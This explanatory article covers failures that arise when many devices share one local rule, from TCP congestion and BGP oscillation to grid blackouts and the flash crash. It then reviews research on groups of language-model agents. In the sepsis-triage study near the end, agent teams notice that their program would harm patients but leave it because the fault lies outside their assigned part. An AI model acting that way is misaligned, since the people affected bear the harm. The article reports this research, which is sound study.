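When a technical standard succeeds, huge numbers of devices with different owners follow the same rule. Parts of the Internet, power grids and financial markets work this way, on a scale no robot experiment has reached. Local rules have caused problems in all three, which engineers and regulators have investigated.

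### A connection that slowed to 40 bits a second

In October 1986 the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters, which had taken half a second to send, now took nearly seven minutes.

*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) explains how the computers' own rules could cause such a collapse. The receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives, and if the sender gets no acknowledgement before a timer runs out, it treats the packet as lost and sends it again. But packets also take longer when the network is busy. At 75 per cent of capacity, the round-trip time can vary by a factor of 16, while the standard timer could cope only with loads up to about 30 per cent. Above that load, computers sent new copies of packets that were merely late, and these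 copies lengthened the queues and delayed more packets.

Jacobson and Mike Karels made seven changes to the networking software in Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system. One was a timer that takes account of how much the delay varies. Others control the sender's *window*, the number of packets it may have in transit at once:

- A new connection starts with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip. After a loss it starts again from one, but doubles only up to half the window it had when the loss occurred.
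- From then on, it adds one packet every round trip until the next loss.

The sender needs no special message from the network, because a lost packet nearly always means a queue has overflowed. On most paths, damage in transit destroys far less than 1 per cent of packets.

Senders cut their rate sharply because queues on an overloaded network grow exponentially, and senders have to slow down at least as fast. They raise it in small steps because a link is easy to overload and slow to recover.

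Jacobson tested the new software with four computers that each sent a megabyte over the same link, which could carry about 25 kilobytes a second.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | About 11,000 | 8281 |
| Packets that were repeats | About 4000 | 89 |
| Speed of each transfer (kilobytes a second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Total speed | 18.5 | 25 |

### Why halving leads to equal shares

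The new rule also tends to divide a link fairly. Suppose two senders share a link that overflows when their packets in transit total 100, and each sender loses a packet when that happens. For simplicity, the table leaves out the brief restart from one packet.

| Event | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link overflows | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Both add 25, and the link overflows | 65 | 35 | 30 |
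| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Both add 25, and the link overflows | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Both halve | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both windows leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both windows halves the gap. Other combinations don't work as well. If both senders grew by doubling, they would go from 40 and 10 back to 80 and 20. If they cut their windows by a fixed number of packets, the gap would stay at 60.

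The argument assumes that both senders lose packets at the same time and have equal round trips. A sender with a round trip of 20 milliseconds adds packets five times as often as one with 100 milliseconds, so it gets a larger share. In Jacobson's test, two transfers were slower because their receivers ran older software that acknowledged several packets at once. This made their senders transmit in bursts and lose about three times as many packets as the others. Jacobson concluded that the computers at the ends can prevent overload but can't ensure fair shares, because only the gateways between them have information about all the traffic.

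Newer rules make equal shares less likely. CUBIC, the default in Linux, keeps 70 per cent of its window after a loss instead of 50. A sender that did this but otherwise followed Jacobson's rule would settle at 62.5 of the 100 packets, and an ordinary sender would get 37.5. At those sizes, each cut would shrink both windows by 18.75 packets. CUBIC also uses a different formula for increases, so real shares vary.

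Other designers changed the signal that makes a sender slow down. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes TCP Vegas, a 1994 design that treats growing delay as a sign of congestion, before any packet is lost. If a Vegas sender shares a link with one of Jacobson's senders, it slows down as the queue builds, while the other keeps adding packets until the queue overflows, so the Vegas sender ends up with less of the link's capacity. Google's BBR also takes delay into account, but its first version did not slow down after an isolated loss, so it could take capacity from senders that did.

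Nobody can force a computer's owner to use a considerate rule, and a company that sends a lot of video can gain by choosing a more aggressive one. Jacobson proposed that gateways drop more packets from any sender that takes more than its share. This would put some control back in the middle of the network.

### Routes that never settle

The Internet consists of thousands of separate networks owned by companies, universities and Internet providers. They find routes to one another through the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours the routes it uses, and each neighbour selects one of the routes it receives. If every network selected the shortest route, they would always stop switching routes eventually. But BGP lets owners set their own preferences, for example to avoid an expensive link, so the networks may never stop switching.

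Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct link to destination D. A prefers to route through B, B through C, and C through A. None of them accepts a route through both of the others, so each uses its direct link when its preferred neighbour isn't routing directly to D.

| Event | A's route | B's route | C's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| A switches to B | Through B | Direct | Direct |
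| B switches to C, so A goes back | Direct | Through C | Direct |
| C switches to A, so B goes back | Direct | Direct | Through A |
| A switches to B, so C goes back | Through B | Direct | Direct |

The last row is the same as the second, so the cycle repeats forever. No other order of events would lead to stable routes. Each network keeps using its direct link only if the next network isn't using its own. Direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

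Two networks that each prefer to route through the other have two stable arrangements, since either one can use its direct link while the other routes through it. But if both switch at the same moments, they can keep changing and never settle into either arrangement.

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, call a ring of conflicting preferences like this a *dispute wheel*. Each network in the wheel ranks a route through the next one at least as high as a route of its own. They proved that if there is no dispute wheel, the networks have exactly one stable set of routes and will reach it in whatever order their messages arrive. This remains true if links fail.

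A dispute wheel doesn't always cause trouble. One example network contains a wheel and still has a stable set of routes, but if a single link fails, no stable set is left. A group of networks could therefore run well for years and then start to oscillate after one ordinary fault.

Such problems are hard to find by checking everyone's preferences. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable set of routes exists is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed set is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Many owners also keep their preferences secret.

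### Preferences that guarantee stability

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, looked for a rule that each network could follow without knowing the others' preferences. They started from the contracts between networks. A *customer* pays a *provider* to connect it to the rest of the Internet, while two *peers* exchange their customers' traffic for free. Gao and Rexford proved that routes always settle under three conditions:

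1. Each network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
2. It offers routes that it learned from a peer or provider only to its own customers.
3. There is no cycle of providers, so no network is indirectly a provider to itself.

The proof works through the networks in two passes. The first goes upwards from customers to providers, starting with the owner of the destination. A network that can reach the destination through a customer will do so, so its choice depends only on the networks below it and settles once theirs have. The second pass goes downwards and covers the networks that have no customer route. Each of these settles in turn, because its providers have already settled and its peers offer it only customer routes, which settled in the first pass.

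In the ring of three, suppose D is a customer of all three networks, B is a customer of A, and C is a customer of B. A and B follow the first condition, because each prefers one customer route to another. C could follow it only if A were C's customer, but then A would be B's provider, B would be C's and C would be A's, which breaks the third condition. So the oscillation can occur only if at least one of the networks breaks a condition.

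Owners can rank their customer routes in any order, and the theorem still holds. It also holds from any starting state and after links or networks fail. The third condition is easy to check if there is a public list of who provides service to whom. In 2001 the Internet had about 11,500 networks with 30,000 connections between them, and a computer could search a list of that size for cycles whenever it changed.

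Network owners also have a financial reason to follow the first condition, because they don't have to pay their customers to carry traffic. Gao and Rexford suggest this may explain why nobody had yet seen the Internet's routes oscillate endlessly. The incentive is stronger than in congestion control, where a sender can gain by breaking the rule.

There are exceptions, however. Griffin and colleagues point out that a company that owns several networks may have no reason to treat them as customers and providers. A network may also prefer a peer's route when the link to its customer is congested. The theorem guarantees only that routes will settle, so it doesn't protect against a network that announces a false route.

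### Solar panels that switch off together

The European power grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This made little difference to the grid when there were few installations.

The *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) by FNN, the German body that writes technical rules for grids, counted about 315,000 installations that needed changes. Their total capacity was about 9 gigawatts, but the reserve for the whole European grid could make up for a sudden loss of only 3 gigawatts, according to *Grid-related ancillary services* by BMWi, Germany's economics ministry.

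Suppose that on a sunny day the grid has 1 gigawatt too much power and the frequency reaches 50.2 hertz. If 9 gigawatts of solar power switch off at once, the surplus becomes a shortage of 8 gigawatts. If the installations instead switch off in ten equal groups, each at a slightly different frequency, the first group removes 0.9 gigawatts and the second leaves a shortage of 0.8, which the reserve can cover while the other eight groups stay on.

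The remedy was to change existing inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output to alternating current, so that they would switch off at different frequencies, according to Stadtwerke Flensburg's *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012). The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), an ordinance that took effect in July 2012, provided the legal basis. Local grid operators had three years to send specialists to do the work. Installations of 10 kilowatts or less, such as those on most family homes, were exempt.

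A single number in a technical rule had led to several hundred thousand inverter repairs. The inverters had many makers and even more owners, which slowed the work. About 90,000 medium-sized installations were due for an upgrade by May 2014, but pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports delays because grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to cooperate.

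Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that this has been compulsory across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to steady the frequency. It also mentions a warning from Germany's information security office that the country could be vulnerable to Chinese interference because many of its inverters come from China. Giving inverters different switch-off frequencies would not help if someone could send them all the same command.

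There was a similar problem at low frequencies. NS Energy reports that other small generators had a lower limit of 49.5 hertz. Low frequency means the grid is already short of power, so generators that disconnect at that point make the shortage worse.

### A blackout caused by high voltage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within 90 seconds. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted as long as 16 hours in some parts of Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents the conclusions of the 49 experts from grid operators and regulators who investigated it.

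High voltage caused the blackout in a way not seen in any earlier European blackout. Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long power lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise at those times.

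Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, as the rules required. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 if its output fell to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was rising and the grid needed it to absorb more.

Shortly after noon, the grid oscillated twice, with power swinging back and forth between regions. Operators stopped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what followed.

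| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
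| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant disconnected to protect its equipment from high voltage. But once disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and reached the limits of other plants.

Several fixed settings made this more likely. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in most of Europe. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the margin was 5 kilovolts at most. Some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, without a delay in which the voltage could have fallen again. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the main grid was at only 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada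 transformer disconnected. The voltage was too high on the side of the transformer connected to the plants.

People could not intervene in time. Spain had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low.

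The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were meant for falling frequency rather than high voltage. When frequency falls, they disconnect customers to bring demand back into line with supply. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that disconnecting customers can sometimes make high voltage worse, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

EPRI, an American research institute, puts more emphasis than the panel on how operators ran the grid. It counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and says that unusually few conventional power stations able to control voltage were running. The electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which have an interest in who is blamed, paid for its review. The panel included members from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, although experts from unaffected countries led it. Both investigations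 still conclude that poor voltage control was central to the blackout.

The panel found no single cause of the blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British research centre UKERC, stresses that neither too much renewable energy nor too little inertia (the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines) caused it. In the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

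Many of the panel's recommendations would change the local rules. It wants wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, shunt reactors to switch automatically, and small solar installations to stay connected during brief periods of high voltage. It also recommends that grid operators check the limits at which plants disconnect. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no power to check whether anyone follows them.

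### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1000 points within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their final report that September. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

The report focuses on a large investor that decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The investor used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. The program took no account of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

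A seller that makes up only 9 per cent of a busy market can still be hard to absorb, because heavy trading doesn't always mean that there are many willing buyers. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon tried to sell them again, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. It would sell 1800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 changed hands, but 9000 if the same firms passed contracts around until the volume reached 100,000, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

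The official account gives this sequence for the E-Mini:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program begins to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell contracts they bought earlier, and the price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
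| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |

The pause came from an automatic exchange rule that stopped trading when the next trades would have moved the price too far. During those five seconds nobody could resell a contract, and other buyers had time to place orders. The program kept selling for about five more minutes while the price recovered, so the market could absorb the sale once there were enough buyers.

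Another kind of pause did harm. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell individual shares had programs that stopped trading after a large price movement, to protect the firm from bad data or heavy losses. So many stopped at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left except at placeholder prices, which firms post without expecting anyone to accept them. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level a few minutes earlier.

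When firms pause trading on their own, sellers' orders keep arriving after the buyers have left. An exchange prevents this when it pauses trading, because buyers and sellers stop together.

*SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (Misunderstood Finance, 2010) reprints the report's lessons, including a warning that high trading volume does not reliably show that a market can absorb a large sale. Some people disputed how much the selling program contributed to the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have added to the pressure on prices, but the feedback between volume and selling doesn't depend on them.

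Within weeks of the crash, the SEC introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. In 2013 a system called Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace them. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. For the largest companies the band is usually 5 per cent either way.

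These limits prevent trades at absurd prices but can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they paused trading more than 1200 times, mostly in funds that hold many different shares. Traders need the prices of those shares to work out what a fund is worth, so a pause in one place made prices elsewhere harder to judge.

### Which shared rules are dangerous

Whether a shared rule steadies a system depends largely on how each device's reaction affects the quantity it reacts to.

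| Device | What it reacts to | What it does | Effect on that quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old timer | A late acknowledgement | Sends the packet again | Longer delays |
| Computer with Jacobson's rule | A lost packet | Halves its window | Fewer losses |
| German inverter before the retrofit | High frequency | Switches off | Lower frequency, but by far too much if all switch off |
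| Spanish solar plant in 2025 | High voltage | Disconnects | Higher voltage |
| Selling program in 2010 | High trading volume | Sells faster | Higher volume |

Jacobson's rule damps a disturbance because each reaction reduces the problem that caused it. The German inverters would also have pushed the frequency in the right direction, but they shared one threshold, so all of them would have acted when only a few needed to. Giving the inverters different thresholds prevents this.

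They would not have been enough in Spain, where the plants did disconnect at different moments. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants, so a higher limit only delayed a plant's disconnection. Such a cascade grows if each disconnection causes, on average, more than one other of the same size, just as a disturbance spreads in a random network of switches with too many connections. The remedy is for plants to absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises, to counteract the rise. Even a corrective response can cause oscillation if the information arrives late, as it did for the programs that chose between two computers.

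The routing example is different because it involves no threshold. One network's choice removes the route that another was using, and the effect travels around a ring of networks until it returns to the first. Gao and Rexford's conditions rule out such rings, so their theorem holds for any number of networks.

Some remedies were much harder to carry out than others. Jacobson's two window rules take about three lines of code each and spread with ordinary software updates. The exchange could pause the E-Mini market with one computer because every trade passed through that computer. The German retrofit needed an ordinance and visits to hundreds of thousands of installations. A designer who puts a fixed rule into devices that other people will own should therefore include a safe way to change it, although an intruder might also use it.

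People can also find such faults before they do damage. The German study identified the 50.2-hertz problem by adding up what the inverters would do if they all followed their rule. Griffin and colleagues showed how routes could oscillate when nobody knew whether this had happened on the real Internet. Spain had warnings too, as EPRI reports that high voltage had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers there before April 2025. The expert panel found similar causes behind a 2024 blackout in south-east Europe. It now wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when the grid as a whole keeps running.

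## Do groups of language-model agents follow the same patterns?

A *language-model agent* repeatedly sends text to a large language model and acts on the reply, whereas routers, inverters and trading programs follow short fixed rules. An ant in Parunak's model only keeps track of whether it is carrying food, but a language-model agent may keep track of a long conversation and the contents of several files. Agents send each other free text, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word messages, so no computer could list every state that a group might reach. A small change in wording can also change an agent's reply. Agents in a group often run on the same model, so they may all make the same mistake.

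For these reasons, nobody can prove in advance what a group of language-model agents will do, although people can do this for averaging agents or TERMES robots. People can still run experiments and look for regularities in how the group behaves as a whole.

### Agreement without a leader

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether agents would agree on a choice that has no right answer. Half the agents started with one option and half with the other. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the others' current choices and had to name the option it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and no instructions to follow the majority.

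The researchers named the options with meaningless letters, k and z, and swapped them at random. When the names were "yes" and "no" instead, the models strongly preferred "yes".

The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimous agreement in each of 20 runs, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

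Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then approximately

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

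| Majority force β | Chance of joining a 60 per cent majority | Chance of joining an 80 per cent majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% |
| 4 | 83% | 99% |

If β is 1 or less, an agent's chance of joining the majority is no higher than the majority's current share, so the group drifts back towards an even split. If β is greater than 1, a small majority tends to grow. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others but heat disturbs it. Cooling the magnet raises β, and the magnetism disappears when β falls below 1.

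Complete agreement needs a larger β. Even when all the others agree, each agent still chooses the other option with probability about e^(−2β). A group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters on average, which is less than one only if β is more than half the natural logarithm of N. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1000.

For most models, β also falls as the group grows, and at some size it drops below the threshold. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1000 agents, the largest group tested. Groups larger than their model's limit take so long to agree that in practice they never do. When 150 Llama 3 70B agents had to split up after every failure to agree, they broke into smaller and smaller groups until each one was stable.

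A group like this is comprehensible in one respect, because a single aggregate, m, predicts how its opinion will develop even though nobody can follow what happens inside each agent. This works for much the same reason as in a large population that mixes freely: every agent reacts only to the overall split. But β has to be measured for each model and group size, and less capable models also reacted differently when the researchers reworded the question. The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

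The task was also much simpler than real work. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that it had no correct answer, reward, unequal information or practical consequences. In a task with a correct answer, a strong majority force could lead agents to follow a mistaken majority. De Marzo warns of this in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, but an experiment without a wrong option can't show how often it happens.

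### Shared names and stubborn minorities

De Marzo's agents could see everyone's choice, but the agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) met only in pairs and remembered only their own recent meetings. In each meeting, both agents picked a name from the same list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each group still settled on a single name.

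The groups also settled on some names more often than others, even when agents tested alone had no preference. This can happen if a preference appears only once agents have a history. Suppose agents with empty memories choose two names equally often, but after a mismatch they keep the first name 60 per cent of the time and the second only 50 per cent. A test of new agents would find no bias, but repeated meetings would push the group towards the first name. Testing agents individually before they interact therefore can't rule out a bias in the group.

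Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name from the established one. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to their name. The informed animals in Couzin's flocks had a similar influence, but the other animals had no preference to give up. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a physics review, also discusses how minorities can influence the choice of a group of AI agents.

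The number of stubborn agents needed varied between models. De Marzo's formula suggests one possible reason, although it describes a different experiment. If a large group has settled on one option and β is 1.2, the formula predicts that replacing about 4 per cent of its members with agents that always choose the other option is enough to switch the whole group. The share rises to about 16 per cent when β is 2 and about 24 per cent when β is 3. A higher β would therefore make the agents harder for an intruder to mislead but also harder for their operator to correct, as is the case with flocks.

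### Which jobs suit a team

Agreeing on a name is not useful in itself, but some studies of small groups have found practical benefits. For example, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites evidence that models give more accurate answers after two of them debate a question.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four kinds of team:

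- *Independent:* the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- *Centralised:* one agent divides the work among the others and checks the results.
- *Decentralised:* all the agents discuss the task with one another.
- *Hybrid:* one agent is in charge, but the others can also exchange some messages directly.

Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps. The table shows how much better or worse three of the teams did than a single agent on four sets of tasks.

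| Task | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis divides easily into parts, since one agent can read regulatory documents while another searches the news. The Minecraft tasks were sequences of dependent steps, such as looking up a recipe, moving the ingredients and making the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and a second to check the stock of materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up part of the budget.

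Teams also did worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. A team had less to gain on those tasks but still had the overhead of exchanging messages. If that pattern holds for newer models, the case for using a team will weaken as single agents improve. The exact threshold depends on the models and tasks in the study.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of how much extra effort the errors caused, based on records of the agents' work. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

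The researchers also developed a formula to predict a team's performance. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results that were not used to develop it, so it was a poor guide to how well a team would do. It was much better for comparing ways to arrange a team, and identified the best one in 87 per cent of new cases.

Adding agents also costs money. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text agents processed while building applications. The amount per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger teams. This measure of cost does not show which team built the best application.

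### How voting removes errors

Kim's independent teams did not compare their answers. If several agents attempt the same step and then vote, they can correct one another's mistakes.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At the time, models that tried to write out a whole solution failed with more than five or six disks.

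The MAKER system gives each agent a single move. The agent receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replies with the next move and the new position. Several agents answer the same question, and the system accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other.

Suppose each vote is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. For every sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead, there is a mirror image, with each vote reversed, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the vote picks the correct answer is therefore

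1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by p/(1 − p), which is 99 if agents get 1 per cent of answers wrong and 999 if they get 0.1 per cent wrong. The table applies this to the whole puzzle.

| Lead required | Wrong moves if 1% of votes are wrong | Chance of a perfect solution | Wrong moves if 0.1% of votes are wrong | Chance of a perfect solution |
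|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 10,486 | Almost 0 | 1049 | Almost 0 |
| 2 votes | 107 | Almost 0 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1.08 | 34% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 0.01 | 98.9% | 0.000001 | Almost 100% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that got roughly one answer in 1000 wrong, and accepted an answer only when it led by three votes. Their system, MAKER, completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

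Small steps are essential to this method. If each agent had to make 100 moves and had a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, only 37 per cent of its answers would be entirely correct. The system would then need many more votes to find matching answers.

### When the same mistake wins the vote

The calculation assumes that agents make their errors independently. Suppose that on ten of the million moves, the position leads the model to give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This hardly changes the average error rate, so a test on a random sample of moves would probably miss it. But with a required lead of three, the wrong answer wins each of those ten votes with a probability of 77 per cent. A required lead of ten raises this to 98 per cent, because more voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong.

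MAKER had a milder version of this problem. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. It happened on more moves than that when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Such answers were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so MAKER discarded them and generated new ones. This reduced shared errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question or using different models to make errors more independent.

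The puzzle is unusually suitable for voting. Every move has one correct answer, the researchers supplied the strategy, and a short ordinary program could solve it. A task such as writing a contract does not divide into a million small questions with clear answers, and nobody yet knows how many important tasks do. The agents also never influence one another. They share the work, but an ordinary program controls it centrally by passing each position to the next agent and counting the votes.

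### Safety as someone else's job

A team can complete every part of a job correctly and still produce something harmful if nobody checks the job as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and treating the required 27 would bring the average cost to at least $1445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

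The basic team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. Its programs generally caught fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator could not have predicted the gaps on either task by testing a single agent or by testing the team on the other task.

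Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for others to deal with. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents that noticed harm sometimes ignored it because the fault was outside their assigned part. Keeping to one's own part is often sensible, but if every agent does so, none may take responsibility for the whole program.

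The researchers then changed how the team worked. The table shows the average effect on the share of sepsis cases caught, and how much of that effect the researchers could explain by changes in testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team (percentage points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
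| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious about its own part. The group chat's gain could be due to chance. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions mentioned safety. The successful remedy resembles Dijkstra's ring, which works only because one machine has a special role.

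The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker in the news task, where it consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also covers only one company's models and treats a single agent's choice as the standard, although that choice may be wrong. For example, a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but it would also spend $4000 on each patient who didn't have it.

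### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource, and compared these groups with a single coordinator that serves everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the paper's four settings, with agents that could message one another.

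| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and booked trips. The coordinator met one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

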